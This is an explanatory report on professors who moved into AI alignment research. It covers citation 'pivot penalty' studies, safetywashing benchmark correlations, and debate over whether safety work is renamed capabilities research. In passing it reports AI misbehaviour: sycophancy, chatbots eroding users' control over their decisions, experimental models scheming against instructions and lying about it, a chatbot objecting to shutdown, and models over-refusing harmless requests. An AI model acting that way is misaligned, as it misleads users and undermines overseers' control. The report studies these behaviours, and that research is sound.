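The new subject has also led him to work with experts in another field. With the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and two others, he studied how to check whether a model's predictions contradict one another. Suppose a model predicts a 60 percent chance of rain, a 50 percent chance of a flood if it rains, and a 40 percent chance of both. These predictions contradict one another, because the first two imply a 30 percent chance of both. A large model can answer far too many questions for anyone to check them all this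 way. The researchers designed a procedure that tests whether the answers are approximately consistent. The checker examines only a few places in a specially written proof and questions a second system, which it doesn't have to trust.

Duvenaud gained access to company data. In the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, he and his co-authors looked for signs that the chatbot was weakening people's control over their beliefs and decisions. The risk was severe in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but it was much more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm, so training a chatbot only to satisfy users could make the problem worse.

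Bengio told Wiblin that deciding to do something about the danger had relieved his anxiety. But the students he would otherwise have admitted miss out on most of the benefits of his change of direction. LawZero offers jobs to researchers and engineers, and even if it grew much larger, it would not replace the doctoral places his lab used to provide.

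## How large is the usual citation penalty for changing direction, and does it apply here?

When scientists move away from their previous work, their new papers usually get fewer citations, and the drop grows with the distance they move. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this "pivot penalty" in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, using 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1980 to 2015. Their results probably overstate how many citations most machine-learning professors lost by turning to alignment, because many of them moved only a short distance and into a fast-growing subject. The results may be a better guide for someone like Aaronson, whose previous work was further from alignment.

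### Measuring a pivot

Hill and colleagues judge how far a scientist has moved by the journals a paper cites. They count how often the new paper cites each journal, then do the same for everything its author published in the previous three years. This gives two lists of numbers, a for the earlier papers and b for the new one:

> pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

To get a · b, multiply the two counts for each journal and add the results. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The fraction, called the cosine similarity, is 1 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, which makes the pivot 0. If the lists share no journals, the pivot is 1. When a paper has several authors, Hill and colleagues average their pivots.

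Suppose a machine-learning professor starts working on the safety of language models:

| Where the cited work appeared | Earlier papers | New paper |
|---|---|---|
| General machine-learning conference | 6 | 5 |
| Statistics journal | 3 | 1 |
| Physics journal | 1 | 0 |
| Language-research conference | 0 | 4 |

Multiplying and adding gives 6 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 33. The lengths are √46 and √42, or about 6.78 and 6.48, and their product is about 43.95. The similarity is 33/43.95, or about 0.75, so the pivot is about 0.25.

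Suppose a quantum theorist's earlier papers cite physics journals eight times, theory conferences twice and machine-learning conferences never. The theorist's first alignment paper cites them once, three times and six times, respectively. The sum of the products is 8 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 0 × 6 = 14, and the vectors' lengths multiply to about 55.9. The similarity is 14 / 55.9, or about 0.25, so the pivot is about 0.75.

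Real papers have an average pivot of about 0.5 when the author stays in the same broad field and about 0.7 when the author enters a new one. The database has 22 broad fields but more than 40,000 journals, so even a scientist who stays in one field cites a changing mix of journals. By this measure, the machine-learning professor has moved less than usual, while the theorist looks like someone who has changed fields.

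### How far citations fall

Hill and colleagues count a paper as high-impact if it is in the top 5 percent for citations among papers from the same field and year. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, 7.4 percent of the papers with the smallest pivots were high-impact, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. Papers with the smallest pivots also averaged about 30 percent more citations than papers from their field and year overall, while those with the largest averaged about 55 percent fewer.

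A straight line fitted to papers from 2010 gives rough estimates for intermediate pivots. A paper with a pivot of 0.25 would have about a 7.3 percent chance of being high-impact, and one with a pivot of 0.75 about a 3.9 percent chance.

Differences between scientists who move a lot and those who don't may explain part of this gap. To check, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, using authors who had published several papers in one journal between 2005 and 2010. Across different authors, going from a pivot of 0 to 1 lowered the chance of a high-impact paper by 7.5 percentage points. Within one author's papers, the drop was 4.1 points. It was still 3.1 points within one author's papers in the same journal, so a move to less prestigious journals or to readers who don't know the author's name can explain only part of the penalty.

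The penalty also remained substantial after the researchers controlled for the author's earlier impact and career length, team size, the number of new collaborators, and grant funding. It appeared in 93.5 percent of the scientific fields with enough papers to test, and in most of them it has grown over time. Patents showed the same pattern.

Looking only at published papers may understate the penalty, because papers with larger pivots are less likely to be published. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints (papers put online before publication) posted between 2015 and 2018. Almost all of those with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal or other formal outlet within five years, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest did.

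Scientists may leave a subject because they have run out of good ideas, so none of this proves that moving causes the drop. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at retractions, which may force scientists who were building on the retracted paper to change direction. They compared 18,505 authors who had cited a paper at least twice before its retraction with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot rose by 0.037 relative to the second group's, and its chance of a high-impact paper fell by 0.7 percentage points.

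If the move caused the whole decline, each extra 0.1 of pivot led to a drop of about 1.9 points, more than twice what the simple comparison of papers suggests. But a retraction can also deprive scientists of a promising line of work or make readers doubt the scientists' earlier results. The retraction data are better evidence that forced moves carry a penalty than a guide to its size for professors like Grosse, who chose a new subject and could keep using their old methods.

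### The rush into COVID-19 research

Hill and colleagues also studied the pandemic, when scientists moved toward a new subject instead of away from a damaged one. They compared about 83,000 papers on COVID-19 with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. These papers were too recent to have many citations, so the researchers rated each one by the share of its journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become high-impact.

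By this measure COVID-19 papers did better than other papers on average, but they did worse when their authors' earlier work was further from the subject. The pivots varied in size. One researcher, who had studied the MERS coronavirus in camels, had a pivot of 0.18. Another, who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines, had a pivot of 0.51 for a paper about a COVID-19 vaccine. A third, who had modeled the spread of crime in cities, had a pivot of 0.95 for writing about forecasts of the epidemic.

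A researcher who moves to a popular subject can therefore do worse than its specialists but better than if they had stayed in their old field. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary papers become high-impact, compared with 12 percent of specialists' papers on the popular subject and 8 percent of newcomers' papers on it. The newcomers' penalty relative to specialists would be 4 percentage points, but their rate would still be 3 points higher than that of ordinary papers.

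The shift to alignment after ChatGPT resembled the shift to pandemic research in some ways. A widely noticed event made a small subject important, and some of the researchers who took it up had worked on closer problems than others. Grosse, who already had a method for estimating curvature, was more like the coronavirus specialist. Aaronson applied cryptography to chatbots, much as the crime researcher applied forecasting models to an epidemic.

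But virology already had many specialists when the pandemic began, whereas Bowman put the number of alignment researchers in 2022 at a couple of hundred. Newcomers to alignment had fewer experts to compete with, and many had spent years on the kind of neural networks that the new systems used. The pandemic results also cover only the first year, when newcomers had had little time to learn, while a professor who turned to alignment in 2022 has had four years to catch up. Wang, one of the study's leaders, told Physics World that changing direction appears to carry a penalty "at least initially".

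The penalty was also less consistent in COVID-19 research than elsewhere. Larger pivots went with lower impact in 59.5 percent of fields with enough COVID-19 papers to count, compared with 89.5 percent of fields for other 2020 papers. Some of that difference may be noise, since the minimum was only 20 papers per field. Still, the difference suggests that a sudden surge of interest can weaken the usual pattern in some fields.

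AI papers may receive extra attention, as COVID-19 papers did. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that scientific papers that use AI are 8.9 percentage points more likely than others from the same field and year to have high citation impact after three years, and 9.6 points more likely after ten. The study isn't about alignment, and it can't show that using AI causes the extra citations. Any such advantage would also matter more for Aaronson, who came from outside AI, than for professors who already had it.

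### Why the measure fits machine learning badly

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which Hill and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for their measure of changes in direction. Publication databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal, so a researcher who cites the same conference every year can appear to have switched topics.

Suppose a professor's earlier papers cite one conference's 2018 proceedings six times and its 2019 proceedings four times. A new paper on the same subject cites the 2018 proceedings twice, the 2019 proceedings three times and the 2022 proceedings five times. The formula gives a pivot of about 0.46, though the professor hasn't changed topic and still cites the same conference. The error is largest in subjects such as language models, where people mostly cite very recent work.

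Preprints can cause the opposite error. If a database counts a whole preprint server as one journal, two papers that mostly cite preprints will look alike even if one is about image recognition and the other about deceptive chatbots.

The ten fields with no penalty included three small areas of computing, among them distributed computing and computer hardware, where papers with larger pivots did slightly better. According to the study's supplement, conferences may explain this, because a new paper at a conference can look like a large pivot and also be highly cited. The larger computing fields showed the usual penalty, but the same problem could make its measured size unreliable.

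Hill and colleagues also repeated their analysis with 154 research fields instead of journals, and still found a penalty. That avoids the problem with conferences, but the fields are too coarse to show how far most of these professors moved. Neural differential equations and AI safety could easily fall in the same field, and then Duvenaud would hardly seem to have changed direction.

The effect of seniority is less clear. In one analysis of papers from 2010, the penalty was steeper for authors with longer careers, by roughly a third after 20 years. But when the researchers compared papers by the same person, among authors who had published equally often, the penalty was smallest for those at least ten years into their careers, though the difference between the groups with the longest and shortest careers was within the margin of error. The study didn't record who had tenure.

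### When staying put costs more

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) studies an earlier upheaval in machine learning. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did so well at recognizing images that much of the field switched to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The study took 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before 2013 and tracked their papers there until 2022.

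They used a language model trained on scientific papers to compare the titles and abstracts of each researcher's new and earlier papers. This method avoids the problem with conference proceedings and can detect a move within machine learning. They measured impact by ranking each paper by citations among papers from the same conference and year.

After 2013, researchers who stayed close to their old work had less impact per paper, the reverse of the pivot penalty. An increase of 0.1 in similarity to their earlier work, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with an average citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower, but also with about 0.28 more papers a year. When Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their average citation rank, researchers who stayed close to their old subjects scored higher.

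The effect on impact was near zero until 2015 and then grew. Only about a fifth of it arose because some researchers kept working on unpopular topics, which received fewer citations. These researchers also did worse than others working on the same topic in the same year. A different test, in which Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, was less conclusive. Those who stayed closer to their old work ranked only about one percentile point lower, and the difference could have been due to chance.

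The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Expertise is an advantage while a subject stays valuable, and researchers who leave it must compete with people who know more about their new subject. When a new method makes the old expertise less useful, staying becomes less rewarding. ChatGPT had this effect on much of language research, so a professor who left a fading topic to study the safety of language models may have gained citations per paper.

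That argument is weaker for Bengio and Aaronson. Researchers who took up deep learning were joining many others in adopting the method that became dominant, while Bengio is designing an alternative to the systems that companies now build, and Aaronson is looking for theorems in a field where most work is experimental. The researchers who moved furthest after AlexNet may also have been those whose skills transferred best, as Bao and colleagues point out, so others could not count on the same result.

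Nobody seems to have measured the citation penalty for moving into alignment. The closest large study of recent moves, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), covers computer science from 1990 to 2025. It labels each researcher as AI, systems or theory according to where most of their papers fell in a given year. Of 918,862 changes of label, 53.8 percent were moves into AI. The researchers most likely to move into AI were in mid-career and at around the 82nd percentile for number of publications.

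Lu and colleagues mention the pivot penalty but don't test whether it affected these researchers. Their categories would also miss most of the professors who turned to alignment. Aaronson could count as moving from theory to AI, but Grosse and Duvenaud were already in AI. The study does show that AI grew from 40 percent of computer science papers in 2017 to more than 55 percent in 2025. In a bigger field, more people can cite a paper, but more papers also compete for the top 5 percent.

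### Ways to soften the penalty

Wang told Physics World that scientists should change direction strategically, for example by basing new work on the conventions of their old field or the one they are entering. He also wanted institutions to offer funding, protected time, or a partnership with an established scholar in the new field. Nature published an editorial with the study. Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that the editorial argued for encouraging and rewarding willingness to explore.

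The study offers only limited support for this advice. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors tended to have more impact, but within each kind of team, authors who had moved further still did worse. This was also true whether or not a paper had a grant. Papers with large pivots cited fewer conventional combinations of journals, which is presumably why Wang recommends anchoring. But when Hill and colleagues accounted for conventionality and novelty in a sample of papers from 2010, the penalty hardly shrank.

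The evidence that a contact in the new field helps is somewhat better, though it comes from people at the start of their careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral applicants who were changing discipline were at a disadvantage, and that a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline reduced the disadvantage by roughly three-quarters. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and it concerns admission, not citations.

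The professors who spent time at Anthropic or OpenAI had most of what Wang recommends. If contacts and protected time help, they probably faced a smaller citation penalty than a professor who tried to learn alignment on their own while teaching.

### What citations leave out

The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, commissioned an evaluation of an earlier draft of the pivot study. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports that the evaluator praised the draft's strong data and broad applicability but thought it neglected the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain the results, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

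Hill and colleagues address some of this in the published version. The penalty was similar whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition doesn't seem to explain it. It also appeared among papers by one author in the same journal, and when they used fields to measure the distance. But they rate each paper separately, so a pivot that led to a poorly cited first paper and a much better fifth one would look like a failure followed by an ordinary success. They also can't measure what a subject gains when an outsider brings a useful method to it.

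Citation counts miss benefits that matter a great deal in alignment. Aaronson's watermark could reduce cheating only if companies used it, however many researchers cited the idea. A technique for making chatbots follow instructions might be cited thousands of times because it makes them more profitable, without making a catastrophe less likely. An evaluation that led a company to hold back a dangerous model could be extremely valuable even if few academics cited it.

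Hill and colleagues did use one measure of practical use, whether a later patent cited the paper. Papers with large pivots did worse on this too, so academic fashion can't fully explain the penalty. Newcomers may make more mistakes or choose less useful problems, which would also matter for safety. But a patent citation is weak evidence that an idea made AI safer, because it shows only that an inventor found the idea useful.

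## Was the result new safety research or existing work under a new name?

Some of the research was new, some was work the labs could have published anyway, and a single paper can be both. Bowman's group had experts write the GPQA science questions for experiments on supervising AI, and other researchers now use them to measure how capable models are.

### The case that only the name changed

Krueger argues that once people study AI safety as a branch of machine learning, it becomes hard to distinguish from capabilities research, which tries to make AI able to do more. A method that makes a chatbot follow instructions removes some dangers, but it also makes the chatbot worth paying for. According to Krueger, most researchers who took up alignment in the early 2020s didn't engage seriously with the risk of extinction, and their methods did little to make AI trustworthy. He feared that the field's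 partial solutions to alignment would make AI very useful without making it safe.

*What just happened?*, an essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, makes a similar complaint about AI companies. It argues that the researchers who first proposed methods of scalable oversight mostly worked in practice on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give more of the kinds they prefer. In one OpenAI experiment, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. The essay's author thinks that someone who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same work. Christiano, who helped develop the method, has argued that it wasn't very important for ChatGPT. The essay's criticism is also relevant to Bowman's group, which made scalable oversight its main subject.

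Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to dangerous technologies. If he is right, a professor who sincerely took up a new alignment problem could do more harm than one who renamed an old project.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's CoRe Safe AI have a milder concern, that a field studying only today's systems could neglect problems that have yet to appear. They still call experiments on today's chatbots an important advance and think the results should inform theory.

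### Does a safety score just follow capability?

Part of the criticism can be tested. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued that if scores on a safety benchmark simply rise as models become more capable, a company can train a bigger model and present the higher score as progress on safety. They called this safetywashing.

They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and combined them into one capabilities score per model. They weighted the tests so that this score captured as much as possible of the variation between models, which came to about 71 percent. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

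> correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of models. Suppose both lists rank five models in the same order, except that the top two are swapped. Those two models each differ by one rank, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. If the second list reverses the first, the sum is 40 and the correlation is −1.

Ren and colleagues set up every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly measures little that they don't. The researchers counted any correlation below 0.4 as low.

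| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its answers to other models' | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
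| GCG | It resists an automated attack on its safety training | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The properties they test may still matter, but if ordinary progress will improve them anyway, safety researchers could do more good elsewhere. Sycophancy seems a better subject for them, since the more capable models were more sycophantic.

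The WMDP figure shows a limit of the method. Knowledge of biology is itself a capability, so this benchmark also largely measures capability, except that more capable models tend to score worse. It is useful for safety because a developer can't raise the score just by making the model better at everything.

The choice of formula can also decide the result. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. A model that is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. A model that is always 80 percent confident but is right 90 percent of the time is less well calibrated, yet its Brier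 score is only 0.10, because it is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure that isolates calibration.

### What later studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior tended to be more strongly related to capability tests than to one another, though the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were an exception. Models that did well on them also tended to refuse more harmless requests in other tests, as one would expect if both kinds of test measure caution.

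A safety test can end up measuring reasoning. In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

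Safety benchmarks for AI agents have similar problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Models' accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a standard knowledge test when averaged across safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 on the safe records alone. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. They also found that small samples can mislead. Among seven models, a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks suggested a trade-off, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

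Researchers disagree about which tests measure capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses ratings from LMArena to measure general capability, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between those ratings and its safety scores. Ren and colleagues had classed LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark.

These studies are good evidence that a rising safety score can be misleading. They are weaker evidence about the professors' work, because a benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still be useful in a well-designed experiment. If researchers try two ways of supervising the same model, for example, a difference in the results can't come from the model's size. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers often ignore such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular. Their method can't assess most interpretability research, which has no established benchmarks.

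### Three papers from the professors who turned

A more direct check is to ask three questions about individual papers:

1. Would the lab have written it before the pivot?
2. Does it address a failure that more capable models would not fix?
3. Has anyone used it?

Grosse's 2023 paper on influence functions is a fairly strong example of new safety research. His lab would probably have improved the method anyway, since it grew out of his work on curvature and Bae's doctoral research, but the lab would have had less reason to ask why a chatbot objects to being shut down. Making a model more capable doesn't show where its behavior came from, and may make that harder to find out, because the training passages that influenced the largest model had a more abstract connection to its answers. Other researchers have tested and extended the method, but there is less evidence that a developer has used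 it to make a product safer.

GPQA, also from 2023, is harder to classify. Bowman had spent years making difficult benchmarks, so his lab could easily have written a very similar paper before the pivot. Its stated purpose was new, though, and the problem of supervising systems that know more than people do gets worse as models improve. But a model's score on the questions mostly reflects capability, and many people have used them to measure that. Wang and colleagues chose GPQA as one of two tests to represent capability when they wanted to separate it from safety.

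Ren and colleagues go further and say that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways of making models more capable. That seems too harsh on Bowman's group, which also ran debate experiments with human judges. But a GPQA score alone doesn't measure whether a person can supervise the model, so citing a higher score as progress on oversight is the mistake Ren and colleagues describe.

The third paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), has the best claim of the three to be new safety research. Sharma led it, and Duvenaud and Bowman were among the co-authors. It probably didn't grow out of Duvenaud's earlier work on differential equations, and in the models that Ren and colleagues tested, more capability didn't seem to fix sycophancy. It is unclear whether the paper changed how companies train their models. Duvenaud went on to study related harms in real conversations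 with Claude. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, count the sycophancy paper as Anthropic's work, which makes it the hardest of the three to credit to a university lab.

Three well-known papers can't represent everything these labs published. Ren and colleagues also warn that people often treat work as safety research just because a famous safety researcher wrote it, and that researchers have an incentive to describe ordinary projects as safety research in grant applications. Less prominent papers might do worse on all three questions.

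### What the professors can say in reply

One defense of safety work on current systems is that they already provide evidence about the dangers of later ones. A reader of Aaronson's blog argued that stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a neurotoxin is a matter of security, and that alignment will become a problem only when AI has a will of its own. Aaronson answered that language models in experiments had already made plans to thwart their creators' instructions and then lied about it. He thought this made alignment a practical concern long before AI surpasses people. His answer is a good argument for studying deception in current models, but it doesn't justify every attempt to make a chatbot more helpful.

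Professors can also argue that their old expertise is the main thing they have to offer. Without his knowledge of curvature, Grosse would have started as a beginner. The study by Desai and colleagues, a team mostly from universities, is another example, although it didn't come from one of these labs. It found faults in AI safety benchmarks using a framework that psychologists published in 1959 for checking whether tests measure what they are supposed to. An old method is therefore weak evidence of relabelling, so the second and third questions matter more than the first.

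Another reply is that universities can study what companies neglect. Strauss and colleagues compared papers on generative AI from six American universities, including NYU, with papers from five leading companies, from January 2020 to March 2025. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, and counted 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers. A smaller share of the university papers were about safety or reliability, about 12 percent compared with about 16 percent of the company papers.

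Universities did pay more attention than companies to some neglected topics. Keyword searches found 53 university papers on misinformation and eight from companies, or about 1.5 percent of the universities' output and 0.5 percent of the companies'. The figures for medicine were similar. Universities have more freedom to study such problems, but they hardly used it to study persuasion, sycophancy and related behavior, on which they had 16 papers and the companies six, about 0.4 percent of each group's output.

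They may not have been able to. Strauss and colleagues, who want companies to give outsiders more data, point out that only the companies can see how people use their products and what goes wrong. When a company does share data with academics, it often requires them to get its approval before publishing. GPQA is the only one of the three papers above that a university group could have produced without a company's help.

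The professors also depend on companies for jobs and for places to spend their leave. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by academics and company researchers, but noted that academic experts constantly move between universities and company labs. A professor who hopes to return to a company, or to place students there, has a reason to avoid research that would embarrass it. The sycophancy paper shows that Anthropic publishes some unflattering results, but readers can't tell from it which projects nobody proposed.

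### Did the newcomers widen the field?

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which examines whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, has the best recent count of safety papers by topic. They used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten major conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Here are the main topics of all 2,182 safety papers from those six years.

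| Main topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18% |
| Resistance to attacks | 127 | 6% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 6% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5% |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 37 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control of AI that may be misaligned | 2 | 0.1% |
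| Everything else | 173 | 8% |

The three largest topics account for 72 percent of the papers. Theory fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025, although the number of theory papers rose from about six to about eight. The share fell more because people working on language models outnumbered theorists than because theorists left the field. This gives some support to the worry at Carnegie Mellon about problems that haven't appeared yet.

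The newcomers also did little to broaden the kinds of harm that safety researchers consider. About 11 percent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, both before and after 2023, and none named Black communities. This is partly because Silva and Oduro classed most research on social bias as ethics. But Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found a similar divide among researchers, with more than 80 percent of the collaborations they studied staying within either safety or ethics.

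Silva and Oduro's count probably understates work on deception and dangerous capabilities. It leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many tests for them appear. It also assigns each paper only one main topic, so a red-teaming paper that touches on deception counts only as red-teaming.

The totals depend heavily on what counts as safety. *Brainrot* (2026) reports more than 2,000 safety papers for 2025 alone, at a similar set of conferences. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27 percent as safety, 31 percent as research on reliability and 32 percent as general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller deliberately used a broader definition, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone renamed old work. But a professor could turn to "safety" by one reasonable definition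 and still be doing ordinary machine learning by another.

Silva and Oduro didn't separate universities from companies, and the comparison by Strauss and colleagues leaves out Toronto, Montreal and Austin, so the professors' own subjects are a better guide to what they added. Grosse and Tegmark worked on interpretability, already the most popular topic. Bowman's group chose scalable oversight, which accounts for about one paper in twenty, and Aaronson's work on theorems belongs to an even smaller area.
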